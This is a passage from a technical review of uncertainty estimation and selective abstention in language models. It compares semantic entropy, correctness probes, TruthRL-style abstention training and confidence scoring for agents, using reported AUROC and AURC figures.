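The model with the higher AUROC also gained more accuracy from abstention, and both gains were modest. According to the conversion formulas, the detector identified about 30% of Mistral's errors and 37% of Qwen's. A perfect ranking would have raised accuracy to 93% for Mistral and 92% for Qwen. The AUROCs alone don't determine the gains of 3.1 and 5.5 points, which also depend on the error rate and the chosen coverage.

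The paper's AURC figures for the realistic set are unreliable. Random rejection has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, which is about 0.25 here, but the paper lists 0.508 and 0.495, as one would expect on a balanced set.

Huang and colleagues found that models produce 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests and give answers people prefer. In their counts for Mistral-7B, a rejector with a fixed threshold of 0.95 accepted 11% of the answers before tuning, and 3.9% of those were wrong. After tuning, it accepted 25%, and 24.8% of those were wrong.

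This comparison doesn't show how much worse the ranking became, because tuning also raised confidence scores overall. A stricter threshold would have offset part of the change. Huang and colleagues also report that the failure AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51 with tuning, and attribute the drop to confident errors that the model repeats when it answers again. A test limited to confident answers leaves out many cases in which the samples disagree, which are the ones semantic entropy detects best.

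The paper reports that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.804 at separating correct answers from confident errors. The test used 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong, from a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training. This result seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that no score added after training can separate these errors well. The limit may apply only to scores computed from the model's outputs.

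### Entropy and probes on the same answers

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured detection and selective prediction on the same answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain any disagreement between the two measures. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams).

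Besides semantic entropy, they tested a correctness probe, which predicts whether the answer will be right just before the model starts to write it. An entropy probe predicts whether semantic entropy will be high, so the model doesn't have to generate extra answers. They also combined each entropy score with the correctness probe using logistic regression.

In 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the score with the best failure AUROC also had the best excess AURC. Two of the exceptions are:

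| Model and dataset | Score | Failure AUROC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.132 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | Semantic entropy + correctness probe | 0.791 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy + correctness probe | 0.785 | 0.138 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Entropy probe | 0.748 | 0.123 |

These reversals can occur with fixed answers because the scores' curves cross, and AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer that it always repeats, so a correctness probe can separate the two but no threshold on semantic entropy can. On BioASQ, the entropy scores for Ministral could bring selective risk below 15% only at very low coverage, while the scores that included the correctness probe could do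 so at higher coverage.

Each test set had only 150 questions. For Ministral, the differences in both metrics are smaller than one standard deviation across bootstrap samples, so the example is weak evidence that either score is better.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the correctness probe generally improves both detection and selective prediction, but their detailed results for semantic entropy are more mixed. Adding the probe improved failure AUROC in only 5 of the 12 cases and excess AURC in 7. For Ministral on the medical exam questions, it lowered AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. One possible reason is that they fitted the combination of semantic entropy and the probe on the same questions as the probe itself, which may have given the probe too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

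A better ranking of answers also didn't ensure that the system met its risk target. For each target between 5% and 30%, Phillips and colleagues chose the most lenient threshold that met it on 150 calibration questions, a method that Zhou and Wang found unreliable. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 and cut excess AURC from 0.094 to 0.046, but the average distance between the target and the actual error rate grew from 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points. This distance counts error rates below the target as well as above it, so it measures how well the threshold was set rather than ranking quality.

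### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a language model to reply "I don't know". TruthRL, one such method, gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and R for abstaining, where R is usually 0. The expected reward for answering is 1 − 2e(x), so the ideal model abstains when

e(x) > (1 − R)/2.

This is Chow's rule with reject cost d = (1 − R)/2, where R is the reward for abstaining. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 correspond to reject costs of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and coverage should rise or stay the same as the reject cost increases.

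Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with each of these rewards on three models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage should have risen with the reject cost but fell from 45.5% at the lowest cost to 38.2% at the highest. The reward for abstaining is therefore a poor way to control coverage.

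To compare TruthRL with a threshold on the original model's answers, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the same coverage c. They split selective risk into

r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A is the number of original errors that training corrected, minus the number of new errors it introduced, per question answered. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, their figures imply the following for every 1,000 questions:

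| | Threshold on semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 727 | 727 |
| Wrong answers by the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Of these, withheld | 237 | 235 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers issued | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL withheld slightly fewer of the original errors than semantic entropy (D averaged 84.3% and 84.6% across the nine combinations), but it had a lower selective risk because it gave better answers. Selective performance differed despite nearly equal detection because the two systems didn't share a fixed set of answers. Part of the older abstaining classifiers' advantage also came from a better classifier.

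D is an imperfect measure of detection because it depends on how often the original model is wrong. Qwen2.5 was wrong on about 80% of the PopQA questions, so withholding questions at random would give a D of about 80%. Semantic entropy reached 92.0%, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached only 78.9%, slightly worse than random. For TruthRL, D also counts a withheld question as a detected error whenever the original model would have got it wrong. The trained model might have answered it correctly, but this can't be checked because it gave no answer.

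Zhang and colleagues propose training the model only to answer correctly, then setting a threshold on a separate confidence score. With a correctness probe fitted to the retrained model, this method had lower risk than TruthRL at matched coverage in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. The comparisons aren't independent, because they cover three reward settings for the same nine combinations. The average advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average. Separate training is therefore competitive, and its coverage can still be adjusted after training. With TruthRL, a confidence threshold can only lower coverage, because the model gives no answer when it abstains.

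Training for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points and improved AURC in 28 of 36 cases, but it often lowered failure AUROC. Selective performance therefore often improved while error detection got worse. When Zhang and colleagues compared several scores on the same retrained model, scores with a higher AUROC generally had a lower, and therefore better, AURC.

Accuracy training can improve a model's answers overall but still raise selective risk at low coverage if it makes the uncertainty ranking worse. When Qwen2.5 answered only the 14.7% of questions with the lowest semantic entropy in Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google, its selective risk was 19.8% before accuracy training and 36.9% after.

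Luo and colleagues trained a model to lower AURC, and it seems to have improved mainly through better ranking, since its accuracy at full coverage was close to that of the alternatives. They also compared stated confidence on questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. The AURC-trained model's confidence averaged 0.89 on the correct answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, while the model trained for accuracy and calibration averaged 0.45 and 0.39. The calibration-trained model had a smaller calibration error (0.05 against 0.24) but a worse AURC.

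The result on medical exam questions rests on very few answers. The model answered 3.0% of the test set, about 38 questions, and got 30 right. The one-sided 95% binomial upper limit on its error rate is about 35%, which is above 25%, so the test doesn't establish that the model reaches the required accuracy of 75%.

### Detecting something other than a wrong answer

A detector is useless for rejection if it detects the wrong event. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested probes on arithmetic problems with two to four steps, some of which had the result of an earlier step replaced with a wrong one. In all five model variants tested, the probes detected the inserted errors almost perfectly but predicted the resulting wrong answers no better than chance.

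The equivalence between detection and rejection doesn't cover this case, because the probe learned to detect an error in an earlier step rather than in the model's answer. Every problem in the failure-prediction test contained an inserted error, so a high probe score was little help in predicting which answers would be wrong. The paper defines an answer as spoiled by an inserted error only if the model solves the clean version of the problem and fails the corrupted one. The four models tested without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of their wrong answers had other causes.

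Suppose a model solves 28% of clean problems and 22% of corrupted ones, and half of the problems are corrupted. With a perfect detector of inserted errors, the model could abstain on every corrupted problem, but the accuracy of its answers would rise only from 25% to 28%.

Testing on inserted errors can also make rejection look more useful than it is. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) studied agents, language models that act through other software, for example to query a database or issue a refund. A second, smaller model scored each proposed action. Accepting only the half with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points when the errors were the agents' own, and by 22 to 30 points when the researchers had inserted one error into each sequence of actions.

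The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the score ranked the inserted errors better, because the two populations can have different error rates. If fewer than half of the actions are wrong, even a perfect ranking can raise accuracy at 50% coverage by at most the error rate.

An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't guarantee these gains, although Zhao and colleagues call them a direct consequence of it. Score S in the earlier list of ten X-ray labels has an AUROC well above 0.5, yet its selective risk is higher at 20% coverage than at full coverage.

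Agreement between repeated attempts was a weak score for two of the agents, because 94% to 96% of their repeated actions were identical. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the second model's scores.

The second model's scores can also rank wrong actions above correct ones. If the correct action needs an unusual value, the second model may assign a higher probability to a wrong action with a more common value. A rejector using this score would then withhold correct actions first. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled examples from each setting to decide whether to treat a high score as high or low confidence.

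They also tried returning the score to the agent with the result of each action, so that it could change its next step. On AppWorld, a set of programming tasks, the success rate rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but the score's AUROC was 0.39 to 0.47, worse than chance, and returning random numbers instead helped just as much. On a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, which was 7.8 points higher than with random numbers. Only the command-line result is evidence that detecting errors helped.
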